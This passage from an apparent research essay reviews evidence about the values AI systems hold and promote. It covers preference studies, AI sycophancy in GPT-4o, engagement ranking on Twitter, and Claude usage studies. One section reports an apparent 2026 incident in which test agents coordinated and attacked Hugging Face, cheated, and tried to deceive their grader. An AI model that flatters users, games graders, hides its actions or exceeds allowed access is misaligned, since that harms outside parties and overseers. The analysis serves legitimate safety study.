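Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, using scores on a general knowledge exam to measure capability. The more capable models had firmer preferences, and their fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, the chance of a preference cycle was below 1%. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

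The same method gives a similar result on a newer model. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios. Only 0.22% of the sampled sets of three formed a cycle, and the fitted scale predicted about 93% of the choices. A third of the scenarios were written to contradict some principle of good teaching, so many comparisons were probably easy.

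GPT-5.1's preferences mostly matched those of a panel of education experts when the experts agreed with each other, but it also favoured one side on questions that divided them. For example, it favoured tutors that respond to a learner's emotions. Of 17 experts who considered emotional support, only one wanted an AI tutor to provide it directly. Eight wanted the tutor to refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on the context. A very widely used tutor with this preference would apply it to millions of pupils while their teachers still disagreed about the question.

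Coherence alone doesn't show that a preference matters. If a model always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet, its choices would never form a cycle and would fit a utility scale perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the preferences they measured are not this shallow. They could estimate an outcome's utility from the larger models' internal activity, and the same utilities partly predicted answers to open-ended questions. The models do seem to have values in the sense used here, at least while answering this kind of question.

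The larger models' preferences were also more similar to each other. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. If they are right, people who use assistants from several companies would get less variety than they might expect.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results are about how GPT-4o values people. Mazeika and colleagues asked it to compare different numbers of lives in different countries, then fitted a curve for each country:

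U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. Two such curves give an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. About ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Lives in China ranked well above lives in the United States, and lives in Pakistan ranked higher still. In a comparison by religion, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life.

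GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The researchers note that the model may deny having such preferences if someone asks it outright.

A moderate leaning towards one nationality can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. Suppose both countries have a = 0.5, where a lower a means that the model responds more weakly to the number of lives. Suppose also that Japan's b is higher by 1.15 and every outcome has a spread of 1. The exchange rate is then e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten to one, but when the two numbers of lives are equal, the model chooses the Japanese lives 79% of the time. With the same 79% leaning, the rate would be about three to one if a were 1, and about a hundred to one if a were 0.25. Part of a large exchange rate may therefore come from responding weakly to the number of lives,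 which is also a fault, but a different one from favouring a nationality.

Other results concern the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The models moderately preferred outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this preference didn't change with model size. Most of the larger models disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though some capable ones were exceptions. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues don't conclude from this that current models resist retraining, and expressing a dislike of having one's values changed is very different from acting to prevent it.

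### Training toward a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to change a model's preferences using a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected members of the public consider a difficult issue together. For each question, a large Llama model played six Americans with ages, jobs, incomes and home states drawn from census data, plus a randomly assigned party. The characters voted on which outcome they preferred, and the researchers fine-tuned a much smaller Llama model to reproduce the vote proportions.

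The small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% after. Its political preferences also moved closer to the centre of the range. On open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training, so the new preferences affected its free answers about as much as the old ones had.

This shows that a company can change such preferences cheaply. It is weaker evidence that the change would carry over to unfamiliar matters, because the training and test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes and each outcome appeared in about 68 questions. The assembly was also a language model's guess at how six strangers would vote without talking to each other, whereas real assemblies exist largely for discussion. If the large Llama model wrongly predicts what a retired nurse in Ohio wants, the small one will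 learn the error.

### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such tests measure a stable property of the model. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option in the middle, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

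They found the same sensitivity in five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the answers to an opinion survey, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often shifted the models' opinions by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another test, the models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express different cultural attitudes. Telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager changed some of the preferences a great deal, and so did asking for reasons before the rating.

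Khan and colleagues also instructed the models to answer as people from particular countries would. Even after an optimising program tuned these instructions, the models' answers were almost twice as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Asking Brazilians would therefore predict Nigerians' views better than asking a model to answer as a Nigerian. This is another reason to be cautious about the simulated assembly.

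*Utility Engineering* predates this criticism but contains evidence on some of the same points. The researchers translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and the labels, and put pages of software code before the question. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes hardly changed. The paper also suggests that a model forced to choose can show indifference by picking the same letter each time. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into 50%, so the method can record a lack of preference.

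If GPT-4o had no leaning between Japanese and American lives, its forced choices should therefore have split close to 50/50, and they didn't. But it showed no leaning whenever it could decline to choose. Perhaps the leaning is too weak to appear when the model has another option, or perhaps training has taught the model that "no preference" is the proper answer to questions about nationality. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

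The effect of a deployed system's preferences depends on whether its task has a neutral option. An assistant asked about the worth of nations can decline to rank them, but one that sorts 500 applications for an emergency grant has to put somebody first. A weak preference that consistently breaks ties in favor of the same kind of applicant could decide who gets the money.

### Choices in dilemmas

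Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mostly a test of stated preferences, in which they ask a model what it prefers. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts models in a detailed situation and asks what they would do. Its AIRiskDilemmas dataset has 3,000 dilemmas written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI system learns that a second AI has exaggerated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping dying patients. Claude also labelled each action with the values behind it, such as truthfulness or care, which fall into 16 classes.

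Each decision counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The researchers used thousands of wins and losses to calculate a rating for each value, the way chess federations rate players. They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more to them. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, both figures are compatible with no relationship. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices. Their choices were more consistent across contexts than their stated views were across different wordings of the question, though the gap was small for GPT-4o.

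The leading models differed in ways that could affect users. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher is supposed to mark an essay only for technique, but the essay hints that the student needs help with problems at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which ranked care among their top three values, chose to tell a human overseer. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked it 10th and 11th, did not. There are reasonable arguments for each decision.

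Chiu and colleagues hoped to use a model's values as an early warning of dangerous behaviour. Actions supported by truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely to involve seeking power as actions that weren't, while those supported by creativity were 2.89 times as likely. Care sounds harmless, but actions it supported were nearly twice as likely to violate someone's privacy and 69% more likely to involve deception. This is plausible, since people also lie to spare each other's feelings and pry into the lives of those they worry about.

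Some of these links are nearly true by definition. The same model labelled both the values and the risks, and an action that upholds truthfulness will rarely involve deception. A better check used HarmBench, a separate test of whether models help with crimes such as hacking. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to behave more safely, and those that ranked care higher tended to behave less safely. Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about one. However, many of the models come from the same few families, so they aren't 28 independent cases.

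These dilemmas still test what a model writes. No trial stops when it chooses to report the fraud.

### A preference for AI-written text

A shopping assistant reads descriptions and recommends something, so a test can come much closer to its ordinary use. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 reduced the human advertisement to a list of facts, and the models wrote new advertisements from that list. The same five models, from 2023 and 2024, wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices, with each pair shown in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also judged some of the pairs without knowing who had written what.

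| Item and AI writer | Models chose the AI text | People chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

If the models preferred AI descriptions only because they were better, people should have preferred them about as often. For products, the models preferred them far more often than people did. The gap was much smaller for papers and films, where people often preferred the AI text too. Only six people judged each kind of item, and they could also say they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary.

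Probably no developer wanted this preference, and it would affect who prospers. A shop owner who writes her own advertisements would lose sales to one who pays for an AI system to write them. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of that system to a tax on entering the market. They also think, more speculatively, that the same bias could gradually push people to the margins of the economy if AI agents come to do much of the trading.

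If each model favoured its own writing, the most widely used assistant would reward people for using it, and so help to spread itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested for this by reanalysing the 21,828 valid choices in Laurito and colleagues' data. He confirmed the general preference for AI text, and every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. But models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the writer's general appeal and the chooser's general taste, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have revealed an effect of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

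Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, also found that the order of the two texts often decided which one the model picked, for about 40% of the items in a typical run. Every pair appeared in both orders, so this effect mostly pulled the results toward 50% and made the preference for AI text look smaller than it was.

Hiring may be different. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), as described by the University of Maryland (2026), suggests that models screening job applicants may favour résumés they generated themselves. Both findings can be true, since résumés and product advertisements are different kinds of writing and newer models may behave differently from GPT-4. If models prefer AI-written résumés in general, any good AI system will help an applicant, but if each model prefers its own work, the applicant has to guess which one the employer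 uses.

### Consistent and random error

A system can also fail without favouring anything in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The system's *incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

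Suppose a business plan deserves 50 points out of 100. A flattering assistant that always gives it 60 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0%. An erratic assistant that gives it 40 half the time and 60 the other half also has a squared error of 100, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 100%. A third assistant gives it 50 or 70 equally often. Its bias² and variance are both 100, so its incoherence is 50%.

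The first two assistants are equally inaccurate, but they would affect the world differently. If ten thousand people submit plans that deserve 50 points, the flattering assistant raises the average score by 10, and too many weak businesses open. The erratic assistant's errors nearly cancel out, as independent human biases do, so it promotes no particular value, but it still misleads everyone who submits a plan. Similarly, an assistant that randomly recommended too much or too little of a medicine would harm people in both groups, even if the average dose were correct.

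Hägele and colleagues gave several models science exams, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, repeating each question at least 30 times. A larger share of the models' error was random on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers that involved more reasoning than usual were more incoherent but about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer was different nearly every time.

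Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

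A model can become more incoherent even as it improves. If bias² falls from 100 to 1 and variance from 100 to 25, the model is far more accurate, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 96%.

These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's one-letter choices fit a single ranking, whereas the other group measured whether its mistakes on a task repeat. A model could have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a task.

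Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on hard tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, so the training target was nearly the same as the intended one. They expect consistent error to dominate as models improve if the training target is itself wrong. The flattering assistant is such a case, because it would flatter more reliably as it became better at earning approval.

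### Systems with more freedom to act

A future agent might work for weeks, spend money and choose its own methods. Today's tests are the best guide to how it would behave when they resemble that work. The product test is fairly close to what a shopping agent does, but an agent is unlikely to face a request to exchange ten American lives for one Japanese life. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking also showed that a model can behave differently with tools than in conversation. Observing how people use deployed systems avoids some of this difficulty.

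A capable system might also recognise a test. Chiu and colleagues studied decisions partly because strong models may misrepresent their values when asked about them, but such models could presumably do the same in an obviously artificial dilemma. A fitness-seeking model would give whichever answer it expected the testers to reward, so its "no preference" between nationalities would look the same as a real lack of preference.

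More freedom usually means longer tasks, and the evidence so far suggests that longer tasks lead to more random error. Companies have a strong incentive to remove this error because customers dislike unreliable agents. One method is to average several attempts. For the assistant that gives 50 or 70, averaging 25 independent attempts would cut the variance from 100 to 4 and leave the squared bias at 100, so nearly all the remaining error would come from flattery. Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions that averaging reduces variance without affecting bias, though they point out that an agent often can't redo an action it has taken in the world. Making agents more reliable could therefore make their consistent preferences matter more.

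How much these preferences matter also depends on the agent's instructions. An agent told to buy the cheapest cable that fits a certain phone has almost no room to favour AI-written advertisements, but an agent told to find a nice lamp could favour them every time, and its owner would probably still be happy with the lamp.

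## What deployed systems have promoted so far

Tests record how a model answers questions that researchers thought of. Deployed systems provide another kind of evidence, because very large numbers of people have read or acted on their output. The longest record comes from recommender systems, such as those that rank social media posts. They are simpler than language models, and most don't write anything, but companies have run them for years on a proxy objective, and hardly anyone reviews their individual choices.

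### Feeds that rank by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten ways a user might engage with each one, such as replying to it, retweeting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Engagement is a proxy for whether the user wants to see the tweet. Twitter also sold advertising, so it had its own reasons to want engagement.

Critics had long suspected that such rankings favour whatever provokes people. This is hard to establish because users also choose whom to follow. If angry tweets get more replies, the reason may be that many people like to follow angry accounts. On YouTube, where critics suspected recommendations of leading viewers to extreme channels, later studies found that viewers often got there through subscriptions and links from other sites.

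Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated the effect of the ranking from users' choice of accounts. They recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order and rated how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

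The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What participants reported | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward a political group | +0.24 |
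| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, Twitter's ranking matched what users wanted slightly better than the most recent tweets did, but it did worse on political tweets, where it mostly added anger. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking increases the time people spend on the site, so time spent rose while the political part of the feed got worse by users' own account. Much the same happens in the simplified recommender that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. The ranking also made readers slightly happier, sadder and more anxious, so it seems to have favoured strong emotions in general and anger most of all.

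Milli and colleagues tested one possible fix, re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's stated preferences were a better guide than their clicks, but they still favoured a picture of politics that flattered their own side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this bias.

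The participants were not typical Twitter users. More than half were under 35, compared with a third in a national survey, and a larger share were Democrats. They also rated every tweet, which people don't do when scrolling normally. But GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets gave similar results for the content, so the anger participants saw in the tweets wasn't only a matter of their perception.

The best studies have mostly found no effect of the ranking on what people believe. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Guess and colleagues on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram during an election campaign. It found no significant effect on how participants felt about their political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A companion experiment on reshared posts found that the posts spread political news but had no detectable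 effect on beliefs or opinions.

Both results can be right, because a tweet can briefly make someone think worse of their political opponents without changing their opinion over several months. The field experiments also couldn't measure all of the ranking's effects. When a researcher changes the feeds of a few thousand people, the politicians and journalists who write the posts still write for everyone else's feed, and they have had years to learn what gets a response. There is good evidence that engagement ranking made political anger more prominent on Twitter, but only weak evidence that it made people angrier in any lasting way, and the experiments that could have found such a change in individuals did not.

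### An assistant trained on approval

The closest real case to the flattering assistant is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Among several changes, the update added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

A 2025 update to GPT‑4o made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*: it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its default personality was the same for all of them.

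The company began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A hypothetical example shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan, and training compares a frank answer with a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training would then push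 the model toward flattery, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher and has the larger weight.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but user approval had helped cause the sycophancy and so was poor evidence that the model was free of it. OpenAI's prepared tests also looked good, though none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

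The company's written specification already discouraged sycophancy, so the episode fits the forecast that a system would end up with a distorted version of its developers' wishes. It also shows that a company can cause the distortion by accident while trying to listen to its users. However, the evidence is one company's account of its own mistake, and nobody outside the company could retrain the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see what difference they made. The account also doesn't measure how the flattery affected people, which would require controlled experiments.

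In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the chatbot rather than the language model itself. The update, which was live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist.

If xAI's explanation is right, a few lines of text were enough to change what every copy of Grok promoted, without any training. Such a fault would be quick to introduce and to remove. Like GPT-4o, Grok was going along with whoever was talking to it, which produces compliments with most users but praise for Hitler with a few.

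### What happens in ordinary conversations

Incidents like these reach the news because they are unusual. Two large studies instead sampled conversations from ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic, which develops Claude, led both, and an outside group would have trouble repeating them because only Anthropic has the conversations.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement as well as facts. A Claude model then listed the values each answer displayed. Anything normative that seemed to shape the answer counted as a value. For example, if someone complained about their job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

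The list contained 3,307 values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events.

Claude rarely opposed its users. It supported the values they expressed in 42.7% of the conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6% and suggested a different perspective in 6.6%. It resisted in 5.4%, and in a little over half of those it refused outright or argued for opposing values. The remaining conversations contained no clear values. In conversations that did, Claude supported the user about two-thirds of the time and resisted about one time in twelve. The strongest resistance usually came when users wanted something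 harmful or explicit, such as hacking techniques.

A few conversations displayed values that Anthropic didn't intend, such as dominance and amorality. Most of these values appeared in about 0.01% of the sample, or roughly thirty conversations each. Huang and colleagues suspect that users had bypassed the model's safeguards, and they passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

These results are reassuring about hostile values, which were very rare, but they reveal much less about flattery. Praise for a bad business plan might well be labelled "helpfulness" and "encouragement". In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude repeated it back, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was proper responsiveness or sycophancy. They also acknowledge that the Claude model that assigned the labels may be inclined to find helpfulness in another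 Claude model's answers. Human checkers agreed with its labels 98.8% of the time, but they judged only whether a label fitted the conversation, not whether the answer helped the user.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to that question. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which an assistant might reduce a person's control over their own life:

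- Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user might hand over moral judgements to Claude.
- The user might hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

They mostly measured the *potential* for such harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does next. This potential can exist without harm, as when a good doctor controls a patient's treatment.

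Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgement, which would be hard to see in a transcript.

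These rates are low, but they apply to a great many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. At the same rates, about 48,000 a day would show signs of an actual distorted belief and 18,000 would show signs of a distorted action. The overall rate could be much higher for an assistant that people used mainly for personal advice. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, compared with around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

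The estimates may be too low, because someone who follows bad advice and regrets it may never go back to tell the chatbot. But labelling errors could also make them too high. A Claude model rated severity on a four-step scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. Agreement within one step is a loose standard for events this rare. If the true rate of severe cases were 0.03% and the model wrongly flagged another 0.05% of conversations as severe, the measured rate would be 0.08%, close to the published figure, and five in eight of the flagged conversations would be mistakes.

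In the worst conversations, Claude most often agreed with false beliefs that users already held. The next most common problem was giving precise answers about things nobody could know. In some conversations, users described ordinary events as evidence that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them they were right. Users typically asked for more, and the claims grew as the conversation went on. In others, Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later said that the messages hadn't sounded like them.

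An assistant like this strengthens each user's existing views rather than spreading one doctrine to everybody, so two users with opposite suspicions could both become more convinced of them. Its own judgement has more influence when it assesses someone outside the conversation. After hearing only one side, Claude called users' partners and relatives toxic or narcissistic and told users what to do about them.

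In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. OpenAI had added the same kind of signal to GPT-4o's training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, so it did not reliably discourage such answers. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but possible causes include changes in Claude, in who leaves ratings, and in how much those people trust Claude.

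### Agents that wanted to pass a test

Developers often train agents on whether they complete a task, so the proxy is a score from an automatic grader. An incident in July 2026 showed in unusual detail what such agents try to achieve. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and it meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

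The incident happened outside public use. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, and OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often deployed agents misbehave, but good evidence about what goals this kind of training can produce.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, most of which had several motives.

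| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

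About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. Other AI agents classified these motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because METR found the two motives hard to tell apart, and in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test by a means other than the intended one.

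The agents' attack on the grader makes it clearer what they wanted. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating and could have submitted it. But they had read that the grader would also check how they got the answer, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

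These agents kept going until they could satisfy the grader as they imagined it, which is close to what Mallen means by fitness-seeking. An agent that wanted to do what OpenAI intended would have reported that the task was impossible, and one that wanted only the right answer could have stopped after finding it. METR noticed that agents often wanted to alter the record of their own actions, and in every case it saw, their stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. That makes the reasoning somewhat better evidence of their motives.

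Other evidence fits less well. Mallen expects fitness-seekers to be selfish, even toward copies of themselves, but these agents shared discoveries freely, and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Many of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance to pass, which explains part of this behavior. But one agent still had much of its budget left and worried about wasting it, and other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

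OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training in which agents are supposed to work together. If so, the agents had learned at least two dispositions, to satisfy the grader and to cooperate with other agents, and the second sometimes overrode the first. Neither disposition required a long-term plan. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought credentials or infrastructure, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted, but they seem to have sought them for the test.

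The agents also had some scruples, but applied them inconsistently. Of 533 agents that had been using the shared messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few refused and called it unethical. While the group was breaking into the company's servers, one agent asked the others about sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to request access, and was told that this would be improper social engineering. This pattern resembles the if-else compromise that all three forecasters thought likely.

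OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the model, the training process rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common over time. Whether the model acted on this disposition also depended heavily on how people had set it up. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same kind of task, giving it the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT uses could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

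Anthropic and Meta have each said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's investigation didn't cover whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI chose the period METR could study and had the right to remove confidential details, though METR says it noted every omission that was important to its conclusions.

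### Who pays, and who notices

Systems optimised for engagement favoured strong feeling, those optimised for approval favoured agreement, and agents optimised for a task score favoured whatever they thought the grader would accept. They also harmed different people. Flattery mostly hurts the user who receives it, and perhaps, through that user, a partner whom the assistant has called toxic. Hostile tweets make the feed worse for readers and also hurt the people they attack. The agents pursuing a task score harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test.

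People are slower to complain about a fault that pleases them. Grok's remarks offended almost everyone who saw them, and xAI withdrew the update within a day. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o pleased many of the people it misled, and it lasted about four days. Twitter had been ranking posts by engagement for years when Milli and colleagues audited it, and in its own experiments it counted the extra time people spent there as a success. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the difference may also arise because restoring an earlier model is easier than redesigning a business. But a fault that pleases users and raises revenue seems likely to last longer than one that embarrasses the company.

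In most of these cases, the company's ordinary measures didn't reveal the problem. Users in OpenAI's trial favoured the sycophantic model. In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents leaving each other messages, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how important this was. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later. OpenAI believes the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

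People monitored all of these systems to some degree, and more than they would monitor the hypothetical assistant. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o because it still had one and staff were reading the reactions over a weekend. Anthropic could look for distorted beliefs because it keeps conversations and pays researchers to study them. The record therefore covers faults that somebody found, and it probably misses slow or subtle ones. None of the systems clearly pursued a strange long-term goal of its own, but a study of single conversations would be unlikely to detect one.

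The record also underrepresents good results, because they don't produce incident reports. No company publishes a technical investigation when its assistant persuades someone to see a doctor in time or talks them out of a foolish investment. Even in the worst category in the Claude study, relationships and lifestyle, about 92% of conversations had no more than mild potential for harm. The study didn't count how many of those users got better advice than a friend would have given them, or advice they wouldn't otherwise have had.

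## How an AI system's values pass to people and to other systems

A system can promote a value by acting on it, as a shopping agent does when it keeps choosing AI-written advertisements. The value spreads much further if users come to share it, or if developers train other systems on text that expresses it. Researchers have measured how much AI systems change people's opinions and, in a few cases, how a trait passes from one model to another. They rely mostly on simulations to study these effects across whole populations over many years.

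### Persuasion in conversation

The largest trials are by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

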